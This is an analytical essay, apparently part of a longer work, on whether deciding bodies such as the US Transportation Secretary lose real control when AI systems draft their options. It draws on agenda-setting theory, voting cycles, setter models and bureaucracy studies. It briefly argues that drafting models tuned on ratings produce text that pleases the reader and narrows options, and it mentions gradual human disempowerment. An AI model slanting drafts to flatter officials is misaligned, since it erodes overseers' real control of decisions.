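# Agenda power when AI prepares the choices: do institutions lose control while humans still decide?

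## What it means to prepare a choice that others make

By the time a legislature, ministry, agency or company board makes a decision, other people have usually identified the problem, gathered evidence about it, narrowed the possible responses to a few and written most of the text. Political scientists have long asked how much power this preparatory work carries. The question has become practical again because institutions now use AI for parts of the work, including listing options, summarising evidence and drafting memos, bills and regulations. People still vote and sign, but whether they still control the outcome is disputed.

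A *deciding body* is the group or official with the formal right to choose, such as a parliament, a cabinet, an agency head or a board. A *drafting system* is an AI system that prepares options, briefs, summaries, agendas or legal text for a deciding body.

### One safety rule from start to finish

Suppose that injuries from side collisions between cars are rising in the United States. The job of responding would fall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the branch of the federal Department of Transportation that regulates vehicle safety. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) lay down who does what on the way to a rule. The Secretary of Transportation approves regulatory documents before they go out, so the Secretary is the deciding body. (The department has also turned to Google's Gemini model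 for help with writing rules.)

Someone first has to notice the problem. The Department of Transportation's public guide, *Rulemaking Process*, lists accident data, inspectors' reports and trouble enforcing an existing rule among the usual triggers for rulemaking. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), NHTSA can act on its own initiative, at the request of Congress or on a petition from, say, a carmaker or a safety group. The Secretary can also start a rule unprompted, but an analyst who reads crash records will probably see the pattern first.

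NHTSA's staff then gather evidence. The procedures call for the best available data, and the published proposal must identify the material studies and models the agency considered, so it won't include a study that nobody looked for.

The next step is to identify the options. The department's guide illustrates the range: leave the matter to car buyers, require a label, require that a part be replaced, require that it be inspected more often, prescribe a thickness of steel, or set a crash test and let manufacturers choose how to pass it. The *option set* is the set of alternatives before the deciding body when it chooses. If the Secretary signs nothing, the existing standard stays in force as the *status quo*. The proposal for a significant rule must discuss the alternatives the agency considered and explain why it didn't choose them, but it need not cover alternatives that no one thought of.

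To get permission to go ahead, the head of NHTSA submits a brief called a Rulemaking Initiation Request. It should cover nine items, including the need for the rule, its legal basis, its likely economic effect and the target dates. A list of alternatives is not among the nine, although the agency may attach other documents. The request goes to the Office of Regulation and Legislation, under the department's General Counsel, which puts it on the agenda of a working group of senior officials. If the working group recommends the request, it goes to a leadership council for approval. The same office writes the agenda for each meeting, circulates the papers beforehand and prepares the minutes afterwards. The *agenda setter* for a deciding body is whoever determines which options reach it, in what order and in what form, and here several offices share that role.

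NHTSA's staff now write the text. Reviewing offices ordinarily have seven calendar days to comment or agree, and the agency has fourteen to address their comments. The Office of Regulation and Legislation then assembles a package for the Secretary to approve or disapprove. A significant rule also goes to the White House budget office for review. After publication the public can comment, typically for 60 days, and the agency prepares a final version for approval. Courts require the final version to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the public could reasonably have anticipated the changes. To go further, the agency must publish a second notice and invite comments again, so the first draft limits what the final one can change. Once the rule is in force, agency staff carry it out through guidance, inspections and enforcement.

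The Secretary normally acts personally only to approve the proposal and the final rule. Senior officials act for the Secretary at the earlier approval stage, and staff do nearly everything else. That alone doesn't make the Secretary a figurehead, because the Secretary chooses the members of the task force to which the working group and the council belong, and can refuse a package. Anyone may also suggest an alternative during the comment period, Congress can overturn a final rule, and a court can set aside one that it finds arbitrary.

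### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists have a theory that describes the Secretary's position. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. In the theory, a *principal* holds the right to decide, and an *agent* gathers information and makes recommendations on her behalf. The agent has his own preferences, so the project he recommends may not be the one the principal would pick if she knew what he knows.

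In this model, the principal can always overrule the agent. But some of the available projects are bad enough that choosing one without information would be foolish. If she is uninformed and his aims overlap somewhat with hers, she does best to rubber-stamp his proposal.

The algebra is short. Let E be the probability that the principal has informed herself, and e the probability that the agent has. Let B be what she gains from her own favourite project, and α, a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of B that she can expect from his favourite. Leaving aside the cost of the effort that learning takes, her expected gain is

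E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers the cases where she knows nothing, he knows the answer, and she signs what he has prepared.

Suppose the agent is informed nine times in ten. If the principal masters half of her files, he effectively controls 45% of them. If her workload grows until she can master only one file in ten, his share rises to 81%, though her formal authority hasn't changed. She loses less from this shift when the agent's interests are closer to hers, which α measures. With α at 0.8, her expected gain falls from 0.86B to about 0.75B. With α at 0.3, it falls from about 0.64B to 0.34B.

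Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. They observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it because they have no time to do anything else. By the same reasoning, limiting a review to seven days favours whoever wrote the draft.

The model fits a drafting system less neatly because its agent has interests of his own, and with software it is unclear whose interests α should measure. They might be those of the company that trained the system or of the official who wrote its instructions. The slant might also come from the training data, without anyone having intended it.

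### Matters that never reach the table

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal receives a proposal, but an older literature deals with questions that never become proposals. Schattschneider (1957) wrote in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." His reasoning starts from the fact that a society has far more potential quarrels than it can conduct at once. A big quarrel pushes smaller ones aside because people have to join forces with those they would otherwise be fighting. Whoever decides what the quarrel is about therefore also decides who sides with whom, which largely determines who wins.

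The side-collision rule shows how this might work. If the question is how strong a car door must be, the dispute is between manufacturers and safety groups. Changing the question to how fast traffic may cross a junction makes it a dispute between drivers and residents, in which manufacturers take no part.

Institutions do some of this sorting without anyone's intervention, because they offer a forum for some disputes and not for others. Schattschneider wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias". He acknowledged that his way of looking at politics "is not something that can be proved". He had parties and national conflicts in mind, so applying the idea to a minister's briefing folder is an extension, though a natural one.

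Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, built on that phrase. They argued that researchers who study only the decisions a community makes miss a second "face" of power, which keeps grievances from ever becoming issues. They called this *nondecision-making* and distinguished it from a decision not to act, such as a council's rejection of a school budget after debate. Their example is a small town, called Springdale in the study they drew on, where school administrators had real complaints. The administrators knew that rural values prevailed, that the town liked to settle everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept their complaints to themselves and nobody had to vote the complaints down.

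Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but held that observers can study both the latent grievance and the bias that suppresses it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) later objected that the concept conflates covert control by particular people with a general bias that nobody in particular exercises. This objection is stronger when software prepares the papers. An option may be missing because someone told the system to leave it out or because of how the system happens to search, and the two causes call for different remedies.

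Bachrach and Baratz also warned against measuring power by counting approvals. If a president sends Congress only the bills that Congress is likely to accept, a perfect record of passage does not show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, a minister who signs every draft may be controlled by the drafter, or may have a drafter who has learnt what the minister wants.

### How a drafting system works

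An official at NHTSA might ask a drafting system for a memo on ways to reduce injuries in side collisions. Many such systems combine a search tool with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes the main operations these systems perform and argues that each steers the result.

The system first retrieves documents. It converts the request and every document in its collection into long lists of numbers, arranged so that texts about similar things get similar numbers, and looks for the closest matches. By then, people have already chosen which documents to include, how to convert the text, and how to word the request. A search about cars may miss a study of junction design because their numbers are too different.

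The system then ranks the documents it has found and passes the top few to the language model. Someone had to set the cut-off, and if it is ten, the eleventh document has no effect on the memo and the official has no sign that it exists. Niu stresses that this needs no censor, because documents drop out merely for scoring low on relevance. Newer systems search repeatedly and reword the query as they go, which widens the search, but they still have to stop at some point.

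Next, the model condenses several hundred pages into one, which means choosing what to drop, perhaps a dissenting study or the margin of error around an estimate. Finally, it writes the draft. Developers tune these models on people's ratings of their answers, which, Niu argues, rewards text that pleases the reader. An official who asks why stronger doors are the best solution is then likely to receive a good case for stronger doors. The draft also arrives as a single finished text, so the official can approve it in a moment but must go back to the sources and write another to reject it. The time and skill needed to check a draft against the underlying record is its *verification cost*, and much of Niu's case depends on it being high.

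That case rests on a proposed mechanism, supported by analogies with the Chinese imperial court, and does not establish how often officials actually check. Human analysts make all of these choices too, and can miss the same study. A minister can ask an analyst what else there was, and an official can ask a drafting system the same question, but unless the search changes, the system's answer will draw on the same few documents.

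AI that prepares choices for people differs from AI that decides individual cases. Niu recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, with dual nationality among its inputs. Applicants marked as high risk faced rigid enforcement and debt collection, and the officers who could in theory review their files could not in practice undo the label. A parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice.

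The two uses overlap somewhat. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that scoring systems also have much of their effect before any final decision, by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. Still, a person who is wrongly judged can complain, appeal and go to the newspapers, while nobody does this for an option left out of a memo about car doors.

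### Five views

Mathematical work on agenda control supports the view that whoever sets the options holds the power, even when voters are free to refuse them. Scholars who observed bureaucracies at work reached a similar conclusion, that the people who draft decisions end up governing the people who sign them. Others disagree with both and hold that a deciding body keeps control as long as it can amend or reject proposals, ask for different ones, or replace its drafters. Still others suspect that the deciding body does lose power, but to the people who own the AI or write its instructions. The *gradual disempowerment* view is that many small replacements of people by AI, each sensible by itself, add up to a permanent loss of human influence over institutions without anyone seizing power.

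Much of the disagreement is about what officials do with AI drafts. If they routinely rewrite the drafts and notice when the options are too narrow, those who say the deciding body keeps control are largely right. If they sign what they get, the agenda setter has real power, and it matters a great deal who instructs the system. Governments that already draft with AI provide some early evidence on both points. Whether a loss of control would be permanent is a separate question, which depends on whether a body that has stopped preparing its own choices could learn to do it again.

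## The view that whoever sets the options holds the power

The formal case for this view starts from a finding in political science that whoever arranges a committee's votes can often decide the result, even when the members understand the options and can reject any of them. Members can partly protect themselves by thinking ahead, but the right to make their own proposals protects them much better.

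### Three voters and three options

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla must choose one response to side collisions: stronger doors (A), a crash test (B) or a warning label (C). Ann ranks them A-B-C, Ben ranks them B-C-A and Carla ranks them C-A-B. They vote between two of the options, then between the winner and the third.

Ann and Carla prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority goes round in a circle, which political scientists call a *voting cycle*. The result then depends on the order of the votes:

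| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

Whichever option enters last wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can pick the result by picking the order.

Members who think ahead can upset this plan. In the first row, Ben can see that B, his favourite, will lose to A, the option he likes least. If he votes for C in the first round instead, C beats A and he gets his second choice. But a chair who expects this can change the order. To get A, she can bring in B last. The first vote is then between A and C, and everyone knows that A would beat B in the second round while C would lose to it. In effect, the first vote decides between A and B, and Ann and Carla prefer A. Every option still has an order that elects it, but the chair now has to know how her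 colleagues reason as well as what they want.

Without a cycle she has much less freedom, because an option that beats each of the others will win in any order. Cycles are uncommon with three voters and three options. If all rankings are equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. If cycles were usually this rare, the argument would have little practical importance.

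### Several issues at once

How often cycles occur depends on how many issues voters are deciding. If the only question is how much to spend, the options lie along a line, and each voter probably likes a budget less the further it is from her ideal. If so, majorities can't cycle (Miller 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*). With an odd number of voters, the ideal of the *median voter*, who has as many voters on one side of her as on the other, beats every alternative.

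This breaks down when there is more than one thing to decide. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla each represent a district, that the three districts share $90 million equally, and that each member simply wants more for her or his own district. A chair now proposes four changes in turn. The figures are in millions:

| Vote | Ann's district | Ben's district | Carla's district | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
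| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 40 | Ann and Carla |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 85 | Ben and Carla |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | Ann and Ben |

Every proposal passes two to one because two members gain from it. After the third vote, Carla's district has nearly all the money. After the fourth, $83 million goes unspent and all three districts are far worse off than at the start.

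Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that something like this is possible in almost any majority vote over several issues. His theorem covers policies that differ along two or more dimensions and are compared in pairs by simple majority vote. It assumes that voters are *sincere*, meaning they vote for whichever of the two options they like better without considering later votes. Unless one policy beats every other, which takes a very unusual arrangement of preferences, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. The original proof assumed that each voter prefers policies closer to her ideal. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and noted that the chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative, as the fourth vote above did.

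The theorem shows that a chain exists, but a chair still has to find it and get voters to follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, described what this requires. The chair must know every voter's preferences and be free to put as many proposals to a vote as she likes, in any order, however different they are from one another. Voters must also be willing to switch for a very small gain.

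They also showed that the chain may be impractically long. If each voter's ideal policy is a point on a map, a median line is a line with no more than half of the points on either side of it. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and it marks the rough centre of opinion. When the yolk is small, a chair can easily move policy towards the centre, but to move it outwards she needs a long series of proposals that swing from one side of the map to the other, which a committee would probably notice.

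### Voters who see what is coming

Ben's trick of voting against his favourite also works on a larger scale. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that if a chair has to announce the whole agenda before voting starts, voters who think ahead can stop her from obtaining any policy that the status quo *covers*. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that would beat A would also beat B. Feld and colleagues note that when there are many possible policies, this may reduce the chair's power considerably.

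For a long time this looked like a good answer to McKelvey, but chairs don't usually have to announce everything in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. The paper finds that she often gets exactly what she wants, even though she can't commit to future proposals and the voters foresee everything she will do.

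Their example has four policies, which the chair ranks W-X-Y-Z from best to worst. The status quo is Z. One set of voters that fits the example is Ann (Z-W-X-Y), Ben (X-Y-Z-W) and Carla (Y-Z-W-X). All three prefer Z to W. There are three rounds, only the chair can propose, and whatever passes becomes the new status quo.

We can solve this by working backward from the last round. There, the chair will propose the policy she likes best among those that can win two votes. That is Y if Z is in force, X if Y is in force, and W if X is in force. If the members rejected her first proposal, Z would still be in force in the second round, and she would propose Y. Accepting Y would lead to X in the last round, and rejecting it would lead to Y. Ann and Ben prefer X to Y, so they would accept Y. Keeping Z in the first round therefore leads to X.

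So in the first round she proposes Y. If it passes, the same reasoning leads to X in the second round and W in the third. The members are really choosing between W and X, and Ann and Carla prefer W. They vote yes three times, and the committee ends up with a policy that every member considers worse than the one it started with.

An agreement to reject every proposal wouldn't protect any of them. Ben and Carla would break it in the last round, when both would do better by accepting Y than by keeping Z, and everyone can see this from the start.

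The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call *manipulability*. For every policy except the chair's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority prefer. If some policy has no such alternative, she may be unable to replace it. The condition almost always holds when policies differ along three or more dimensions, and it holds whenever the chair can add money for particular districts to a bill. Three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. A chair whose bill concerns only one or two issues may therefore gain by adding other issues to it, including settled ones.

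The chair's power also requires a deadline and the sole right to propose. Ali and colleagues point to earlier work in which the chair is severely limited if the question can be reopened forever. In this example, thinking ahead doesn't protect the members, but the right to propose Z again at the end would.

### Take it or leave it

Many legislatures don't let a chair lead them along such a chain. Feld and colleagues point out that parliamentary procedure in the English-speaking tradition normally puts the status quo to a vote last, so whatever survives the earlier votes must still beat the existing law. The chair can then do no better than to offer only her favourite among the policies that would beat the existing law.

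Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much power this leaves her. Their *setter model* has a single issue, such as the size of a budget, so it does not rely on a voting cycle. Voters face a *closed rule*, under which they can only accept or reject a proposal, rather than an *open rule*, under which they could also amend it.

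Suppose three voters would ideally spend 30, 50 and 70 million on a service. Each prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to her ideal. The status quo is 20 million, and the official who writes the proposal wants 90 million.

The voter at 50 is 30 away from the status quo, so she will accept any budget up to 80. The voter at 70 will accept up to 120. The voter at 30 will refuse anything over 40, but the official needs only two votes. The official proposes 80, and it passes if an indifferent voter votes yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume. The middle voter has now approved a budget exactly as far from her ideal as the one it replaced.

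In general, if m is the median voter's ideal and q is a status quo below it, the highest budget that can pass is

m + (m − q) = 2m − q

With the status quo at 45, the limit falls to 55. The official, the voters and their wishes are the same as before, but rejecting the proposal now leaves the voters much closer to what they want. If the status quo is already at 50 or more, no increase can pass.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a new one the department can get voters to approve. In a cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge wouldn't depend on the state of the old one. When the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge that every voter thinks is too expensive.

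Congress was considering a bill to make federal programmes justify their whole budgets every few years, starting from zero. Romer and Rosenthal thought a fallback above zero would better control the budgets of important programmes. If overloaded committees can't examine every programme, and a majority would never let an important one close, an agency can ask for a great deal by making zero the only alternative to its request.

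Under an open rule, which allows amendments, the result changes. Once the official has proposed 80, someone can move to replace it with 50. The voters at 30 and 50 prefer 50 to 80, and no further amendment can beat 50, so the budget ends up at the median whatever the status quo was. This is the strongest objection to the setter model, and the model's inventors accepted its force. Rosenthal wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

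Amending a budget is easy, however, because anyone can replace one number with another. Replacing a 200-page rule on door strength with one on junction design takes evidence, legal work and time. Members who have the right to amend but nobody to draft the amendment may in practice face something close to a closed rule. The guarantee of a return to the median also holds only for a single issue. With several issues, amendments can set off the cycles described above.

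### A drafter that wants nothing

The official in Romer and Rosenthal's model wants a large budget and acts strategically, knowing what voters will tolerate. A drafting system might have no such aim, but its proposals could still change the result.

Suppose that an AI system drafts the budget and, out of habit, always proposes 65. Perhaps the budgets in its training data were generous. It doesn't know the voters' preferences and isn't trying to exploit the status quo. If the status quo is 20, its proposal passes, because the voter at 50 would rather be 15 above her ideal than 30 below it. If the status quo is 45, she is only 5 away from her ideal and the proposal fails. The following table compares the outcomes:

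| Status quo | Official who wants 90, closed rule | Habitual proposal of 65, closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 65 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

This application to AI is hypothetical, but it shows that voters can lose control without anyone else gaining it. In the first two rows, they get 65, a figure nobody specifically wanted. They do better than they would with the ambitious official, and would do better still with a system that habitually proposed 50. The system's habit matters most when the status quo is bad, which is also when people are most likely to want a draft quickly.

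The same arithmetic applies to a single person who signs. A minister whose ideal is 50 will prefer a draft of 65 to a status quo of 20. She can send it back and ask for 50, but only if she has time for another draft and realises that 50 is possible.

### A flying club and committees in the laboratory

The best-known field test of agenda control took place at a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Two members, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, had their own preferences and helped to prepare the agenda. They divided the decision into a series of votes, using what they knew of the members' wishes to design an order that would lead to the fleet they favoured, and the club chose that fleet.

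One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, so Levine and Plott, who published the story in 1977, followed it up with laboratory committees. They paid each participant according to which option the committee chose, which let them fix everyone's preferences and vary the agenda. The agenda influenced what the committees chose. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they wrote that control of the agenda alone seemed able to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

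Later experiments in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) suggest a possible limit to this power. They compared committees under simple majority rule with committees under a closed rule, where only one person can make proposals. Under both rules, the *core* predicted the choices fairly well. An outcome is in the core if no *decisive coalition*, meaning a group whose agreement is enough to fix the outcome, prefers something else. Under simple majority rule, any majority is decisive. Under the closed rule, no coalition is decisive without the proposer, so she can protect an outcome that most of the others would like to change. The committees' choices were therefore not chaotic, but they did depend on who could make proposals.

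### Oregon's school budgets

The stakes were much larger in Oregon, where voters had to approve many local school budgets by referendum. School officials wrote the proposal, and voters could only accept or refuse it. If they refused, the district could levy only the amount that state law set. In Romer and Rosenthal's somewhat simplified description, that amount was a base tied to the district's 1916 spending that grew by 6% a year. By 1971 it would have been about 25 times the base, but many districts had such a low base that the amount was still close to zero.

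This made Oregon a good place to test the setter model. If voters got the budget the median voter wanted, an accident of accounting from 1916 shouldn't affect what schools spent half a century later. But if officials could exploit a bad fallback, districts with a low fallback budget should spend more.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. After accounting for income, the tax cost to households and the number of pupils, it estimated that schools couldn't operate on a fallback below about $211 per student, and that proposals were about 14% higher in districts just below that threshold than in those just above it. The threat of closure was real, since some Oregon districts had failed to pass a budget and closed their schools for months.

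Voters could reject a budget more than once, but officials usually cut it little or not at all. The first proposal passed in 69 districts. Of the other 42, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three proposed a slightly higher one, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 passed a budget by the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that officials learned from a defeat. They suggested that turnout rises and some opponents change their minds as school closure gets nearer.

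Officials also benefited from what voters didn't know. The districts received an average of $229 per student in state aid, but the estimates indicate that voters behaved almost as if it didn't exist, so a dollar of aid added a dollar to spending and took nothing off local taxes. Voters also thought the fallback was worse than it was, which made the threat more effective. A better summary of their district's finances might have weakened the officials' position without changing the voting rules.

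Districts with a low 1916 base might differ from the others in ways the model misses, perhaps because they had grown quickly since then, so a change in the law provides a better comparison. From 1987 to 1990 Oregon gave districts a "safety net", under which the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. The setter model predicts this result, because officials still wrote the proposals but voters could reject them without cutting spending below the previous year's level.

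The pattern is stronger in some places than in others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget referendums in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76 and found that officials in large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while those in small districts proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted. The results also come from mass electorates that knew little about school finance. A minister should be harder to exploit as long as she has an expert staff.

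### Why legislatures don't cycle endlessly

Most laws stay the same from year to year, even though McKelvey showed that majority voting can lead from any policy to any other. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) offers an explanation. If a legislature votes on one dimension of policy at a time, that can be enough to stop majorities from moving from one policy to another.

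Suppose that a safety rule has two parts, the strength of a door and the number of months that manufacturers have to comply, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Ann's ideal is 30 for strength and 70 for time. Ben's is 50 and 30, and Carla's is 70 and 50. If they vote on each part separately under an open rule, they will settle on the median of each, which is 50. A proposal to raise strength to 60 would then fail because Ann and Ben oppose it, and a proposal to cut the time to 40 would fail because Ann and Carla oppose it.

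A single bill containing both changes passes, however, because Ben and Carla are both closer to 60 and 40 than to 50 and 50. Ben gives up something on strength for a gain on time, and Carla does the reverse. Holding separate votes kept the rule stable by preventing this bargain.

Real legislatures do this by giving committees separate subjects and setting rules about which amendments are relevant. Shepsle's argument therefore explains the stability, but it should only partly reassure anyone worried about agenda control, because whoever decides whether two matters belong in one bill can determine whether the bill passes. An AI system that drafts a single text from a broad request makes such decisions as it writes, even if nobody thinks of them as procedural.

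The political scientist William Riker added that people choose the rules too, so those who keep losing have a reason to change them. He coined the word *heresthetic* for the art of arranging a choice in order to win it. Unlike rhetoric, which wins by persuading people, heresthetic can work without changing their preferences. A politician can change the order of votes, vote against their own favourite as Ben did, or bring in a new issue that splits the majority. The last tactic resembles Schattschneider's point about deciding what a quarrel is about.

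Riker believed that cycles were common in politics and that skilful politicians exploited them. Gerry Mackie later re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that they didn't hold up. Ingham (2013) thinks that Mackie greatly overstates the case, and finds neither good theory nor solid evidence that deliberation affects cycles as its defenders hope. The frequency of real cycles therefore remains in dispute, which weakens any argument that relies on McKelvey alone. The dispute doesn't affect the setter model, because the Oregon officials needed only a bad fallback and the sole right to propose.

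One of Riker's examples shows an agenda setter losing. In AD 105 the Roman senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a consul who may have killed himself or been murdered by his household. Pliny the Younger favoured acquittal. His side was the largest of the three but lacked a majority, and it would have lost a straight vote on whether to punish the freedmen at all. He therefore persuaded the senate to count all three groups at once, expecting the largest to win. The leader of those who wanted execution anticipated this and moved his followers to banishment, which apparently won. The senators could defeat Pliny's plan because all three options were in front of them, and they couldn't have switched to banishment if nobody had raised it.

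## The view that drafting offices come to govern those who sign

The senators who outmanoeuvred Pliny understood the case as well as he did, and in most models of agenda control voters likewise know what each option would do. But a minister who signs a long safety rule rarely knows as much about it as the staff who wrote it. Scholars of bureaucracy have argued for about a century that this gap in knowledge shifts power to the staff, even when nobody restricts the minister's options.

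### Amateurs and experts

In *Bureaucracy*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that a political master dealing with a trained official is always a "dilettante facing the expert". Officials spend their careers on one subject and know the files. Weber thought that an elected president, a hereditary king and a parliament that can bring down the government all have the same disadvantage.

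Officials increase their advantage by keeping secrets. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought officials defend it far beyond those fields. He expected them to resist any parliament that tried to investigate for itself, because "bureaucracy naturally prefers a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament".

Weber's example of a powerless master is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, whose officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber argued that an absolute monarch is in some ways worse off than a constitutional one, who also hears from critics outside the government. Ignoring an order is different from drafting one, but in both cases the ruler depends on the officials he is supposed to check.

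Weber thought rulers could sometimes keep control of their officials. He pointed out that being indispensable doesn't make a group powerful, since slaves didn't govern the economies that depended on them. A bureaucracy will also work for whoever controls the top of it. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see the ministers he had trained to depend on him carry on as if nothing much had happened. Rulers can replace a difficult official with someone who wants the promotion, or have experts argue with one another in a council and then decide. In business matters, private firms know more than officials do because they bear the losses from their own mistakes. For the side-collision rule, those firms would be the carmakers.

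The word "always" is therefore too strong if we read it as a claim about every ministry. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) explains that Weber's bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model for comparing real cases, and that critics are wrong to treat it as a description or a recommendation.

### A price that only the bureau knows

In 1971 the American economist William Niskanen built a model around one kind of official secret, the cost of a service. In the model, a bureau provides a service to a single sponsor, such as a legislature, and the head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget. Both sides know what the service is worth to the sponsor, but only the bureau knows what it costs. The bureau offers one package at one price, which the sponsor can only accept or reject.

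Suppose the service is crash tests, and Q tests a year are worth 100Q − Q² thousand dollars to the legislature, so each additional test is worth less than the one before. Each test costs $60,000.

| Tests | Value to the legislature | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The legislature would do best with 20 tests, but the bureau offers 40 for $2.4 million, the most it can get the legislature to accept. The extra 20 tests cost more than they are worth, and they use up the whole net benefit of the first 20. Romer and Rosenthal's budget official similarly relied on a bad fallback, but Niskanen's bureau has a further advantage because the legislature doesn't know that 20 tests would cost only $1.2 million.

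In the model, the sponsor is remarkably passive. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in 1983 that a legislature can conceal how much it would pay and demand a list of prices for different amounts of the service. Niskanen first assumed that officials want the largest total budget, but later that they want the largest surplus over what the service actually costs.

A drafting system has no salary to raise or department to enlarge, so the motive in this model would have to come from the people using it. An agency head who wants 40 tests could ask the system for a persuasive case for 40 and send the legislature nothing about the option of 20.

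### When it makes sense to sign without reading

The sponsor in Niskanen's model approves a bad deal, but the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can be right to approve what she is given.

Suppose a minister has four draft rules on her desk and can't tell them apart. One is worth 10 to her, one is worth nothing, and each of the other two would do 20 worth of damage. Her staff have studied all four and recommend the one they like best. Six times in ten their favourite is also hers, and otherwise it is the worthless one. She can do one of four things:

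- If she picks a draft at random, she can expect (10 + 0 − 20 − 20) ÷ 4, which is −7.5.
- If she signs nothing, she gets 0.
- If she signs what her staff recommend, she can expect 0.6 × 10, which is 6.
- If she studies the drafts herself, she gets 10, minus the cost of her time.

Studying the drafts gains her 4 more than following the recommendation. If the time it takes is worth more than that to her, she should sign the recommended draft, even though she knows she'll get the wrong rule four times in ten. She isn't being lazy, and nobody has deceived her.

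This depends on the staff never recommending a harmful draft. If they recommended one in those other four cases, signing would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and she would do better to sign nothing. To decide whether to trust an AI system, an official therefore needs to know how harmful its bad drafts are as well as how often it writes good ones.

The model also lets both sides choose how hard to work. As before, E and e are the chances that the principal and the agent know the answer, B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α measures how close his aims are to hers. Let b be the value of the agent's own favourite to him. Each side keeps working until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

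(1 − αe)·B = cost of slightly more checking by the principal

(1 − E)·b = cost of slightly more work by the agent

The first line means she checks less when her staff are competent and share her aims. The second means her staff work less when she often overrules them, because their work is more likely to be wasted.

To see what happens when she gets busier, let B and b both be 10. Suppose the staff's effort costs them 5e², and that checking costs the minister 7E² when her workload is light and 13E² when it is heavy. Solving the two equations gives the following results:

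| Aims | Minister's workload | Minister knows the answer | Staff know the answer | Staff effectively decide | Minister's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (α = 0.6) | Light | 50% | 50% | 25% | 4.75 |
| Close (α = 0.6) | Heavy | 20% | 80% | 64% | 5.32 |
| Far apart (α = 0.1) | Light | 69% | 31% | 9% | 3.66 |
| Far apart (α = 0.1) | Heavy | 36% | 64% | 41% | 2.32 |

When a minister and her staff have similar aims, being busier makes her lose control of most decisions but leaves her better off. Her staff work harder because she interferes less, and she spends less time checking. When their aims are far apart, the same loss of control hurts her. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal does best to take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they can then trust that she will be too busy to interfere much.

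Their model also gives a reason for the secrecy Weber described. An agent whose aims differ from the principal's may do better by withholding information that would help her investigate for herself. He might also submit a proposal late, so that she has less time to find its flaws.

The gain in the second row of the table came from staff who worked harder when the minister left them alone. An AI drafter doesn't work less hard when someone overrules it, so the only drawback of checking its work is the time it takes. This reason for signing without reading is therefore weaker than with human staff.

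### The emperor's red brush

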